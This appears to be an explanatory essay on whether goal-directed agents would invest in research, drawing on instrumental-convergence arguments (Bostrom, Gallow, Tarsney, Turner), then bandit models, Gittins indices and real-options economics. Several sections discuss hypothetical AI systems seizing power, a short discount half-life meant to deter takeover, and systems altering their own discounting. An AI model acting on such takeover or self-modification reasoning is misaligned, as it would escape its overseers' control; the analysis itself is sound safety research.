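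Bostrom also considered an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. It could then check again, and acquire more resources for further checks. Bostrom's example assumes that checking has no relevant downside for the agent and that no alternative has a higher expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

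If checking has even a very small drawback for the agent, it will eventually stop. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.09 percentage points and the second by 0.009. If each check is as bad for the agent as a one-in-a-million fall in its chance of success, it stops after three, because a fourth would gain it less than that. An agent that wants only its 32 paperclips never stops, because it has no other use for its time and materials. Almost any additional aim, such as saving electricity, would make it stop.

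New technology can't do much for this agent either. Even a perfect inspection machine would raise its chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, so the research would be worthwhile only if doing it lowered that chance by less. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has no such limit on what it can gain. Bostrom reserved his strongest claim about self-improvement for agents with "fairly unbounded" goals that are in a position to become the first superintelligence. As an example of an animal giving up an ability it no longer needs, he described the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a rock to live on and then digests part of its own brain.

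### Does discounting shrink costs as much as benefits?

Bostrom argued that an expanding agent would keep expanding even if it discounted the future at a constant rate. Its resources can grow only as a power of time, because nothing travels faster than light, while discounting shrinks their present value exponentially. But the agent also discounts the resources it will spend on later probes. For a probe launched in 100 million years, both the resources spent and the resources gained are worth almost nothing today.

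Bostrom added that the two shrink equally only up to a constant factor. This factor comes from the lag between paying for a probe and benefiting from it. Suppose a probe costs C in year t and brings in resources worth R after another L years. At a continuous discount rate of r, it is worth launching if:

R × e^(−r(t + L)) > C × e^(−rt)

Dividing both sides by e^(−rt) leaves R > C × e^(rL). The launch date cancels out, as Bostrom argued, so an agent will make the same decision about an identical probe today or in 100 million years. But the lag remains. If it is 100 years, the probe must bring in 2.7 times its cost at a discount rate of 1%, 148 times at 5%, and about 485 million times at 20%.

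The lag also grows with distance if the agent launches from home and wants to use the results there. A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 20 years to reach a star 10 light years away, and its results take at least another 10 years to return. At a rate of 5%, they must be worth about 4.5 times the cost. For a star 100 light years away, the lag is 300 years, and the results must be worth more than 3 million times the cost. The agent can shorten each step by launching from places it has already settled, but it has to reach those places first.

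Bostrom's argument therefore explains why an agent might keep expanding, but not why it would start. Inventing the first probe uses resources now, which the agent values in full, while the benefits come only after the research and the journey. A high discount rate or a short horizon can therefore still rule out the invention.

### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Gallow pointed out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. He argued that the same applies to technology, using the example of an agent that has to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to develop advanced technology or hoard resources would only delay the delivery.

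This is correct unless the research saves more time than it takes. Some people suggested to Gallow that research would have a low cost for a superintelligence. He replied that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the cost low assumes something about the agent's desires. His reply is only partly convincing, because the length of a delay depends on the agent's abilities, even though how much the agent minds the delay depends on its desires.

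Thorstad uses "goal realization" for the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and "goal pursuit" for the claim that agents are likely to seek those things. The second claim is harder to establish, partly because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

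He also distinguishes seeking something from seeking it to an extreme. Most people want to be paid for their work, but very few want to control the world. An agent can pursue better technology in the same limited way. For example, buying a faster till is little evidence that a shop would put all its resources into research.

### Random goals

Gallow wanted to know what a superintelligence would do if nobody knew anything about its desires, so he modeled them as random. A "world" is a complete way that things could turn out, and the agent gives each world a number for how much it likes that world. The numbers are independent of each other, and each is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below the same average.

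Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. The proof relies on symmetry. Each set of desires that favours research over starting at once has an equally likely counterpart, with the likes and dislikes swapped, that favours starting at once.

When an agent has three or more acts to choose from, it can be more likely to choose some than others. If the values it assigns to outcomes follow a normal distribution, it is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because an act with one certain result may be wonderful or terrible, while the good and bad results of an uncertain act tend to average out. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. Since the results of new technology are hard to predict, he thought this was some reason to expect agents to pursue it less.

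Gallow also found that agents tend to favour choices that leave them more options later. In one example, an agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes, it has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day, because the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite. This tendency would favour research that opens up new options. But he found no general tendency to pursue technology, and the uncertainty of research would make agents less likely to choose it.

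### Do the best plans begin with research?

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, accepted the result about pairs of plans but thought it answered the wrong question. The reader imagined an agent with a million steps to change a world made up of 1,000 numbers. A "small edit" changes one number by 0.01. If the agent spends one step on "improve technology", each later edit changes a number by 0.1.

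One plan might make a million small edits, and another might make one improvement and then 999,999 larger edits. A random agent may be equally likely to prefer either plan, even if the best plan overall begins with the improvement for almost every set of desires. Gallow's result compares two particular plans, so it doesn't answer the reader's question about all the plans that include better technology.

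A smaller example shows why this might happen. An agent has ten moves to bring a number from 0 as close as possible to a random target between −1 and 1. Each move changes the number by up to 0.01, or by up to 0.1 once the agent has spent a move on better technology. Without the technology, it can reach only targets within 0.1 of zero, which make up 10% of the range. For the other 90%, its best plan includes getting the technology. If every target lay within 0.1 of zero, it would never need the technology. The reader's argument is therefore strongest for goals that require a large change to the world and weakest for goals the agent can already reach.

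Gallow answered that he was "not at all confident" about the million-step case. Better technology would give the agent more choices, which favours it, but would also make the future less predictable, which counts against it. The reader then suggested removing both effects by making every consequence certain and keeping the number of available actions fixed.

With those changes, the argument depends on whether the agent values similar worlds similarly. If it gives every history of the world an unrelated random value, and each first action leads to the same number of histories, the best plan is no more likely to begin with "improve technology" than with any other action. Other readers thought Gallow was wrong to treat the values as unrelated. Most goals that people can describe treat similar worlds alike. For example, an agent that wants paperclips will like 1,001 of them about as much as 1,000.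 Those readers are probably right about such goals, but the conclusion then depends on an assumption about the agent's goals.

Another reader objected to using random goals at all, arguing that what matters is how often real training methods produce each goal. Thorstad similarly says that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and denies that he could easily have had the opposite preference. Counting all possible goals is therefore a poor way to predict which goals a trained system will have.

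### The price of a stronger position

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He also uses random goals, but doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the final outcomes. If one position gives the agent the whole range that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might extend the range this way, though he considers that an idealisation.

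Research rarely meets these conditions because it takes time. An agent that stops to invent something can no longer deliver the milk in ten minutes, so each choice lacks something the other offers. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve such trade-offs.

His results also show that an agent may accept some loss or risk to reach a stronger position. The better it can already do, the less it should accept. Suppose a new technology would guarantee success, but trying to develop it might ruin everything. The paperclip agent, which is already 99.9% sure of success, should accept at most a 0.1% risk of ruin. An agent with only a 1% chance of success by its existing means should accept a risk of up to 99%.

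Agents may also want different kinds of power. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. In a version of his example with ten outcomes, one technology lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25% and leaves the other nine equally likely. An agent that would be happy with nine of the ten should choose the first, which guarantees success, while the second leaves an 8% chance of the bad outcome. An agent that wants only one of the ten should choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%.

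An agent with a small goal can often achieve it easily, so it has more use for technology that prevents failure than for technology that opens up new possibilities. Bostrom's examples, planetary defences and repeated checks, are meant to prevent failure.

Tarsney thinks his results are most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Such power would tempt most agents unless they already expected a very good result or would have to give up a great deal to get it. He expects the results to be much less predictive in a world of many competing agents.

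### What Turner's theorems show about the discount rate

In 2021, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved several theorems about agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. According to Thorstad, they showed that if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state gives the agent at least as much power as the second under most ways of rearranging the rewards. A state's power is the average value the agent could obtain from it by acting as well as possible.

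The theorem holds for every discount factor γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. But "at least as much" allows for ties. When γ is 0, the agent gives no weight to later states, so all its actions are equally good and the theorem holds trivially. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that the best strategies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but only for γ close to 1, which means very little discounting.

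The theorem also doesn't settle whether research is worth a delay. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay in whichever state it chooses. It can choose from two states now, or from ten after ten steps of unrewarded research. The better of two rewards averages 0.67, and the best of ten averages 0.91. With a γ of 0.99, the delay reduces the 0.91 to about 0.82, so research is still better on average. With a γ of 0.95, the delay reduces it to 0.54, so the agent should choose now. The theorem doesn't cover this case because research delays every future it opens up, so those futures don't include a copy of the ones available immediately.

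Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose developers replaced the single state in which an agent is off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents would tend to go there. If the reply is that an agent would see little difference between these states, then their number is a poor guide to its choice. Similarly, an agent has little reason to do research that leads to a thousand nearly identical paperclip designs, even though the research adds a thousand options.

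### Goals that expire soon

Carlsmith lists the conditions under which an AI system would have reason to try to take over the world. One is an adequate temporal horizon, meaning that the system cares about a period long enough for the plan to succeed and for the system to use the power it gains. A takeover cannot help a system fetch coffee within five minutes if the takeover would take longer than that. Likewise, an agent has reason to do research only if it cares about a period long enough to finish the research and use the results.

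The usual arguments for AI risk often assume that an AI system will care about the whole future, which Carlsmith considers a weak point. Developers may want systems that can, for example, make money over the next year, but that only gives them a reason to build systems with a horizon of about a year. One reader replied that people would not want a sharp cut-off, because they might prefer much better coffee that arrives a second after it. Discounting later benefits gradually avoids the cut-off, but it also means that a large enough benefit can justify a long delay.

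A LessWrong contributor proposed giving a prototype AI a very short discounting half-life, which is the time in which a future result loses half its value, and estimated how short it would have to be to deter the AI from taking over the world. The Earth contains about 6 × 10^27 grams of matter, so a paperclip maker might, with a generous margin, gain 10^30 times as much by taking over the world as by working normally. This is about 2^100, so a delay of 100 half-lives would cancel the advantage. With a half-life of one second, the system would ignore any plan that took more than about 100 seconds to pay off.

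Making the payoff 1,000 times larger extends the acceptable delay by only ten half-lives. But at an ordinary discount rate of 5% a year, the half-life is about 14 years, so a payoff 10^30 times larger would justify a wait of nearly 1,400 years.

Other contributors found gaps in the proposal. The system will still start a long plan if doing so requires no sacrifice at all, since a heavily discounted benefit is still a benefit. Discounting also doesn't rule out gambles on tiny chances of immense rewards. One commenter imagined a system that assigns some probability to being able to send 10^30 paperclips back in time.

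If a system makes as many paperclips as it can every few minutes, and the same work also expands its factory, its output and power could both grow exponentially without it ever planning far ahead. Such growth is less likely if the system has to choose between making paperclips and expanding. It then has reason to expand only if its capacity doubles in less time than the value of later paperclips takes to halve.

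The commenters also discussed whether a system would remove its own discounting. A system with a constant discount rate has no reason to, because the change would sacrifice results it values now for later ones it values less. People often discount at a higher rate over short delays than over long ones. A system that did the same would want its future self to be more patient than it is today, and might change itself to make that happen.

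### Sorting goals by size, deadline and cost of research

"Bounded", "local" and "short-lived" describe different limits on a goal. Protecting one planet forever is local, but neither small nor short-lived. Making as many paperclips as possible by Friday has a deadline but no limit on output.

| Goal | Deadline | Cost of research to the agent | When research is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver milk as soon as possible | None, but every minute counts | Delay | If it saves more time than it takes |
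| Make 32 paperclips, with no other aims | None | None | Whenever it makes success any more certain |
| Make 32 paperclips and save electricity | None | Electricity | If the small gain in certainty is worth the electricity |
| Make as many paperclips as possible by Friday | Friday | Lost output | If the extra output by Friday exceeds the lost output |
| Protect one planet for as long as possible | None | Resources it could use for protection now | If the added safety, after discounting, is worth more than the resources |
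| Make as many paperclips as possible, ever | None | Lost output now | If the later output, after discounting, is worth more than the lost output |

The two agents making 32 paperclips differ only in that the second also cares about electricity. The first cares only about the paperclips, so it has no reason to stop looking for better ways to check its work.

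## Choosing between uncertain research and a known method: bandit models

In most of the examples so far, the agent knows before it starts the research how much faster or cheaper a new method will be. In practice, an agent often has to try a method to find out how good it is. Mathematicians study this problem as the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines, or arms, whose payouts he doesn't know. In each round he plays one and sees what it pays. The machine with the best record will probably pay the most in the next round, but a less familiar one might pay more over all the rounds after that.

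For an agent considering research, the familiar arm is its existing method and the unfamiliar arm is a new line of work. John Gittins, after whom the standard solution is named, wrote his 1968 doctoral thesis on allocating resources in chemical research. Many later papers use the example of medical trials, where each treatment is an arm and each patient is a round.

### One trial and one later choice

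Suppose an agent will do a job twice. Its existing method works with a known probability p. It knows nothing about a new method, so it considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). The first trial of the new method therefore has a 1/2 chance of success. The agent's estimate of the success rate then rises to 2/3 if the trial succeeds and falls to 1/3 if it fails.

Let b be the weight of the second job relative to the first, and suppose p is between 1/2 and 2/3. An agent that tries the new method will keep it after a success and go back to the old one after a failure. On average it gets:

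1/2 + b × (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × p)

An agent that uses the old method both times gets p + bp. Trying the new method is better if:

p < (1/2 + b/3) / (1 + b/2)

If the second job doesn't count, the threshold is 1/2, and the agent should choose the method that is more likely to work now. If the second job counts fully, the threshold is 5/9, or about 56%. An agent whose existing method works 52% of the time should try the new one if b, the weight on the second job, is more than about 0.27. It accepts a slightly lower chance of success on the first job to get information it can use on the second.

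The weight b can be greater than 1 if the later job is larger than the first. If it is ten times as large, the threshold rises to about 64%. The threshold can't exceed 2/3 however large the later job is, because a single success can raise the agent's estimate only to 2/3.

### Why exploration falls near a deadline

With more rounds, we can find the threshold by working backwards from the last one. For an agent that doesn't discount and has the same uniform prior, the results are:

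| Rounds left | The new method is worth trying if the old one works less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 64% |

An agent whose existing method works 60% of the time should try the new one with four rounds left, but not with three. In both cases the agent gives up a 60% chance of success for a 50% chance in the round it uses for the trial, but with four rounds left it has one more round in which to use what it learns. A trial in the last round has no information value because there are no later rounds in which to use the result.

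This also means that an agent should explore early. If a trial isn't worthwhile with ten rounds left, it won't become worthwhile later unless something else changes. With enough rounds left, a trial is worthwhile whenever the existing method sometimes fails. These results describe an ideal agent, and experiments can test whether people and language models behave the same way.

### The Gittins index

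An agent with many possible lines of research faces a much harder calculation, because what it should do with one line seems to depend on what it knows about all the others. A formula in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) implies that working backwards through 100 rounds with only three treatments takes about 1.1 billion calculations. Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 that the agent can instead give each line a number, calculated only from the discount factor and what it knows about that line, and always pursue the line with the highest number.

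This number is the Gittins index. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, explains the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. For a new method, the index is the success rate a known method would need for the agent to be indifferent about which to use first. It is also the highest value, over all possible rules for when to stop using the arm, of this ratio:

(expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted time until stopping)

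Discounted time counts the first round as 1, the second as γ, the third as γ² and so on, where γ is the discount factor. A stopping rule can depend on past results but not future ones. The threshold for the two-job case is a ratio of this kind. Under the rule "try once, and use it again only if it worked", the expected reward is 1/2 + b/3. The expected discounted time is 1 + b/2, because the agent has a 1/2 chance of using the method again on the second job.

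Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules in Clinical Trials*, published index values for an endless series of rounds. Converted to success rates, their figures for a new method with a uniform prior are:

| Discount factor per round | Before any trial | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 71% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 62% | 75% | 43% |
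| 0.9 | 70% | 80% | 50% |

A more patient agent will pass up a better existing method to try the new one, and it will tolerate more failures from the new one. If the existing method works 45% of the time, all three agents should try the new one, but after one failure only the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should try it again.

The effective planning horizons for these factors, 1/(1 − γ), are 2, 4 and 10 rounds. Before any trial, the thresholds for the first two factors, 56% and 62%, are almost the same as those for agents with exactly two and four rounds left. The agents differ later because a deadline gets closer, while a constant discount factor keeps the effective horizon the same. Katehakis and Derman point out that 1 − γ can also stand for the chance that the whole experiment ends in any given round. An agent with the same chance of being shut down in each round therefore has no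 reason to explore less as time passes, while an agent that knows its shutdown date does.

*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) proves a simple approximation for very patient agents, whose discount factor γ is close to 1. If rewards follow a normal distribution, an arm's Gittins index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about the arm's average reward, which is the value the agent thinks the average will fall below with probability γ. A very patient agent should therefore treat an unfamiliar method as if it were about as good as it could plausibly be.

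The index can therefore favour the method with the worse record. In an example from Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, the agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and a choice of two drugs. Read with a uniform prior, the index table implies that one drug has worked once in three uses and the other five times in eleven. Their estimated success rates are 40% and 46%, but their indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156, so the agent should narrowly prefer the first. (Weber's slides give slightly higher success rates, because they add the prior to the counts twice.)

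### Why ranking by the index works

Weber's lecture also gives a proof that needs very little algebra. Suppose a casino charges a gambler each time he plays an arm. The arm's index equals the fair charge, which is the most he would pay per round to play the arm at least once more, with the right to stop whenever he likes. If disappointing results push the index below the current charge, the casino lowers the charge to match, but it never raises the charge after good results.

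With these charges, no strategy can make a profit on average, so the gambler's expected winnings can't exceed the charges he expects to pay. The charges on each arm never rise, and they depend only on that arm's results, not on when he plays it. If one arm's charges are 10, 10, 9 and 5, and another's are 20, 15, 7 and 4, he pays the largest discounted total by taking them in the order 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4. He gets this order by always playing the arm with the highest charge. This strategy also breaks even on average, so its expected winnings equal the largest discounted total he could expect to pay, and no other strategy can win more on average.

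### Giving up on a better method

An agent that follows the Gittins index can permanently abandon a new method even when it is better than the existing one. Suppose the existing method works 60% of the time and the agent's discount factor is 0.9. The new method's index is 70%, so the agent should try it. Half the time, the first trial fails, the index falls to 50%, and the agent goes back to the old method. Edwards (2019) explains in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* that this switch is permanent, because the agent already knows the old method's success rate and learns nothing from using it that could change its choice.

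After that one failure, the new method still has a 16% chance of being better than the old one. Abandoning it isn't a mistake, because the agent expects to lose more by testing it further than it would gain from the information. But using the best method is a different goal from identifying it. Villar and colleagues found in simulations that bandit rules gave more patients the better treatment than ordinary trials did, but were less likely to detect a real difference between treatments. They also reported that nobody had yet used the bandit solution in a clinical trial.

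### Weitzman's search rule

Research often produces nothing useful until it is finished, unlike a drug trial, which can cure the patient who takes part in it. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this kind of research in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his model, called Pandora's problem, an agent has several closed boxes. Opening a box costs money and takes time, and reveals a prize. The agent can stop at any point and take the best prize it has found. One application Weitzman had in mind was an organisation that has several possible technologies for making the same product and will use only one.

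In his main example, the interest rate is 10% per period and the research department can develop either or both of these technologies:

| Technology | Cost | Duration | Possible savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 1 period | 100 or 55, equally likely |
| Omega | 20 | 2 periods | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise nothing |

Alpha is cheaper, faster, less risky and better on average. Researching only alpha is worth 55.5, and researching only omega is worth 19.7. But if the department can research both in turn, it should start with omega. This plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

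To find the best order, Weitzman gave each project a reservation price, z. This is the size of a guaranteed prize that would make the agent indifferent between taking it and doing the project first. If a project costs c, has an uncertain prize x and takes long enough that 1 received at the end is worth β today, then:

z = −c + β × (the average of whichever is larger, x or z)

The agent should start with the project that has the highest reservation price, and stop when its best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining project. An existing method counts as a prize the agent already has. In the example, the reservation price is about 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha.

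Risky projects can come first because the agent doesn't have to use a bad result. A prize below the reservation price z doesn't affect z, however small the prize is. If alpha's worse outcome were 0 instead of 55, researching alpha alone would be worth only 30.5, but its reservation price would still be 55.8. A very good result lets the agent stop without paying for the other projects. But if all projects aim at the same prize, the agent should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

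The order also depends on how patient the department is. At an interest rate of 10%, it should try omega first. At 11%, the reservation prices are about 54.1 for omega and 54.8 for alpha, so it should start with alpha. It should then stop whatever it finds, without trying omega, because even a saving of 55 is more than omega's reservation price.

### Where the rules fail

Weitzman's problem is a special case of the bandit problem, as Weber shows by treating an opened box as an arm that pays a steady income. The general index theorem requires independent arms, a constant discount factor and infinitely many rounds (Banks and Sundaram 1994, *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*). Arms must also stay unchanged while the agent isn't using them.

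The theorem no longer holds when there is a fixed end date. If Weitzman's research department has to finish within two periods, it doesn't have time for both projects and should choose alpha, even though omega has the higher reservation price. With three periods, it should start with omega because it has time to fall back on alpha. Weitzman expected a binding deadline to favour less risky projects in general. The thresholds for agents with one to five rounds left are still exact, because they compare a single new method with a known one. With several new methods, Villar and colleagues treat the time left as part of each arm's condition. The arms then change even when nobody uses them, so the original theorem doesn't apply.

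The same problem arises when other people are improving a method. In an ordinary bandit model, an option can't get better while unused, so the model doesn't cover an astronomer who gains by waiting for a cheaper computer.

Switching costs are easy to account for when two methods have known yields. A one-off cost of c for adopting the new method is equivalent to reducing its yield by c × (1 − γ) in every round, where γ is the discount factor. A cost of 1 therefore takes 0.1 off each round's yield when γ is 0.9, and 0.5 when γ is 0.5. But Banks and Sundaram proved that when yields are uncertain, no index can always give the best choice, even if every switch has the same cost. An agent should be more reluctant to leave its present method if it might incur another cost to return. Whether it will return depends on the other methods, so an index calculated from one method alone cannot account for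 it.

*A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* calls the bandit problem with switching costs intractable, but describes a partial solution by Asawa and Teneketzis, which gives each project one index for continuing it and another for switching to it. Weitzman's rule avoids this difficulty because the agent pays for each project only once and can return to an earlier result for free. Free return is realistic for a design the agent can keep on file, but not for a factory it has to rebuild, and even less so for an investment it can't reverse.

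Research projects are also often related, so work on one shows whether another is likely to succeed. Suppose an agent has ten rounds, doesn't discount, and has an existing method that yields 50 a round. A new theory has a 30% chance of being right. Method C, which relies on it, yields 100 if the theory is right and nothing if it is wrong. Method B yields 45 if the theory is right and 35 if it is wrong.

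The agent should start with method B, even though it is always worse than the existing method and any index based on its own yields would rank it lower. One round of B lowers output by an average of 12 but reveals whether C will work, which is worth an average of 135 over the other nine rounds. Testing C directly reveals the same thing but lowers output by 20.

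## Irreversible research spending and the value of waiting for information

In a bandit model, an agent learns about a method only by using it. Other information, such as next year's prices or a government's decision on a tax, arrives whether or not the agent does anything. If the agent can't recover its money after investing, it may do better to wait for this information, even when investing today would be profitable on average.

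The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck illustrated this with a factory that makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. In the version in *TIØ 1*, a set of lecture slides on financial engineering in energy markets, the factory costs 1,600 and takes no time to build. A widget sells for 200 this year. From next year on, the price will stay at either 300 or 100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

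A firm that builds a factory now for 1,600 sells one widget immediately for 200. Its later sales, at an average price of 200, are worth 2,000 today, so building now gains it 600. If it waits a year and the price rises, the factory will be worth 3,300, or 1,700 more than it costs. If the price falls, the factory will be worth only 1,100 and the firm won't build it. A 50% chance of gaining 1,700 next year is worth about 773 today, which is more than the 600 from building now, so the firm should wait.

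Delay by itself makes the firm worse off. If it waited a year and then built the factory whatever the price, it would gain only 545. Waiting is worthwhile because the firm can avoid building when the price is low, which adds 227. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the choice. Raising the high price from 300 to 500 would make both plans worth more, but waiting would still be better by 173.

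Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, used the same example with all the amounts halved and pointed out that waiting has this value only if the investment is irreversible and the firm can still make it later. If the firm could resell the factory for 1,600 after a bad year, building now would be worth 827, more than waiting. The firm should also build now if it would have no later chance to do so. The same is true if the factory cost less than about 1,283, because the sales lost by waiting would then outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment.

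Economists call the opportunity to invest later a real option because it resembles a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the cost of investing. *Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models firms facing an undecided change in tax policy. In the model, firms stop investing until the government decides, then take up the projects they had set aside.

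### How large a margin to require

The factory's owner learns everything after one year. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied projects whose value keeps changing unpredictably. Suppose an agent can pay a fixed cost F at any time for a project whose benefits have a present value of V. This value grows by an average of g a year, with random changes whose yearly standard deviation is σ. The agent should invest when V reaches:

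F × ε / (ε − 1), where ε = 1/2 − g/σ² + √((g/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the discount rate, which must be higher than g. Otherwise the agent would always gain by waiting longer. McDonald and Siegel (1982), an earlier version of the paper, gives these thresholds:

| Discount rate | Standard deviation of yearly changes | Average growth | Invest when benefits reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0% | 2.0 times the cost |
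| 2% | 20% | 0% | 2.6 times the cost |
| 5% | 14% | 0% | 1.6 times the cost |
| 2% | 14% | −5% | 1.2 times the cost |

Greater uncertainty raises the threshold project value at which the agent invests, because an agent that waits can invest if the value rises sharply and decline if it falls sharply. Higher expected growth in the value also raises the threshold. A higher discount rate lowers it because waiting postpones the benefits.

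Impatient agents are still less willing to invest, because they value future income less. Suppose a project costs 100 and its income has no tendency to grow or shrink. With the figures in the first row, an agent with a 2% discount rate should wait until the project's benefits are worth 200, which requires an income of 4 a year. An agent with a 5% rate needs benefits worth only 156, but that requires an income of 7.8 a year.

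Pindyck found that a higher interest rate raises the threshold, because he held the project's yearly income fixed as a share of its value. Under that assumption, a higher interest rate also means the project's value grows faster. An agent's projects don't grow faster just because the agent becomes more impatient, so McDonald and Siegel's version fits that case better.

McDonald and Siegel also considered projects that might suddenly become worthless, for example because someone else introduces a better product. A 3% chance of this each year has the same effect on the threshold as adding 3 percentage points to the discount rate. If the option expires on a known date, the threshold on that date equals the cost, since the agent can't wait any longer.

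### Research that produces its own information

The firm loses only time by waiting for news about widget prices, but an agent that wants to know whether an idea works usually has to do some of the research. Starting now can therefore be better than waiting.

The project from the earlier example costs 100, takes five years and then saves 20 a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5%, the savings are worth about 311 today if the idea works, but here it has only a 20% chance of working. The agent pays 10 now for a one-year trial and 90 next year for the other four years of research. If the agent commits to both stages at the start, it pays about 96 in present value for savings worth 62 on average, so it should reject the project.

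But suppose the trial shows whether the idea works, and the agent can stop after it. The agent then pays the 90 only if the trial succeeds. On average it gains about 35, so it should start the trial. Starting is worthwhile if the idea has more than a 4.4% chance of working, compared with about 31% if the agent has to commit to both stages. The agent would learn nothing about the idea by waiting a year before the trial.

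The trial can be worthwhile even if it's unreliable. If 90% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones pass, the agent still gains about 10 on average. The order of spending matters more. If the agent had to spend 90 to find out whether the idea works and then only 10 to finish, it would lose about 30 on average and shouldn't start.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a general rule for research with many small stages. The agent gets a benefit only if it completes every stage, but it can stop at any point. As it works, it revises its estimate of the final benefit. The model assumes that the remaining uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the expected remaining cost. For a project with an expected cost of 100, the rule gives these minimum benefits:

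| Standard deviation of the final benefit | Smallest expected benefit that justifies starting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | about 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

In the last row, the finished project might have a negative expected benefit, even before subtracting the research cost. The agent should still start, because it can abandon the project if the results are bad. When the standard deviation is 125, about 1.25 times the expected cost, the chance of a very good result is enough to justify starting a project with an expected benefit of zero.

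In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied this rule to a proposed US government programme to make liquid fuel from coal. Using data from 1980, they assumed that $10 billion would pay for three to five full-sized plants and resolve much of the uncertainty about costs. If the results were good, an industry producing a million barrels a day could start in ten years.

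At a discount rate of 5%, an all-or-nothing decision would require the fuel to be about $2.50 a barrel cheaper than oil. With the option to stop, the programme was worth starting even if the fuel was expected to cost up to $11 more. The estimated difference was $14 more, so the case for starting depended on oil prices rising. If coal were the only cost that rose with the price of oil, real growth in oil prices of more than 1.5% a year would be enough.

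In their formula, raising the discount rate from 5% to 10% has the same effect as raising the programme's cost from $10 billion to about $33 billion, so a more impatient government would need the fuel to be about 60 cents cheaper than oil to justify starting. The cutoff was less than half as high when the government had only one chance to stop, so the benefit depends on reviewing the research regularly and being willing to end it.

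### When a project has both kinds of uncertainty

Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992) separates technical uncertainty, which an agent can resolve only by working on a project, from uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not the agent invests. In one set of calculations, a finished project is worth 10, the agent can spend at most 2 a year on it, and the interest rate is 5%. Without uncertainty, the agent should start if the expected cost is below 8.9. If technical uncertainty makes the standard deviation of the total cost as large as the expected cost, this limit rises to 13.8. If the prices of labour and materials instead fluctuate with a standard deviation of 20% a year, the limit is only 4.9.

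With both kinds of uncertainty, the limit is 7.6, lower than with neither. An agent may therefore have good reason to delay research when it is mainly uncertain about the future cost of equipment or the demand for the product. Pindyck thought research programmes would often be an exception to the general rule that uncertainty discourages investment, because their technical uncertainty can be very large.

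He showed how much the source of uncertainty matters with the example of nuclear power plants in 1982. Generating capacity was worth about $2,000 per kilowatt, and the average expected cost of building it was $1,435. With ten years of construction and no cost uncertainty, a plant was worth building if it cost less than $1,550 per kilowatt. Technical uncertainty alone raised this limit to between $1,609 and $1,881. Cost fluctuations, mostly caused by changing regulations, lowered it to $1,251 or $867, depending on their size. With the larger fluctuations, it would have been worth stopping work on plants already 40% complete.

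### How long delays can weaken the reason to wait

An agent that waits for good news may have to wait again while it builds what it needs to profit from the news. Suppose the widget factory takes a year to build. The firm pays 100 to start and 1,650 when the factory is finished, which together have the same present value as the original 1,600. If the price has fallen by then, the firm can abandon the factory and lose only the 100.

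| Price from next year | Gain from starting now | Gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 for certain | 400 | 364 |
| 250 or 150 | 400 | 409 |
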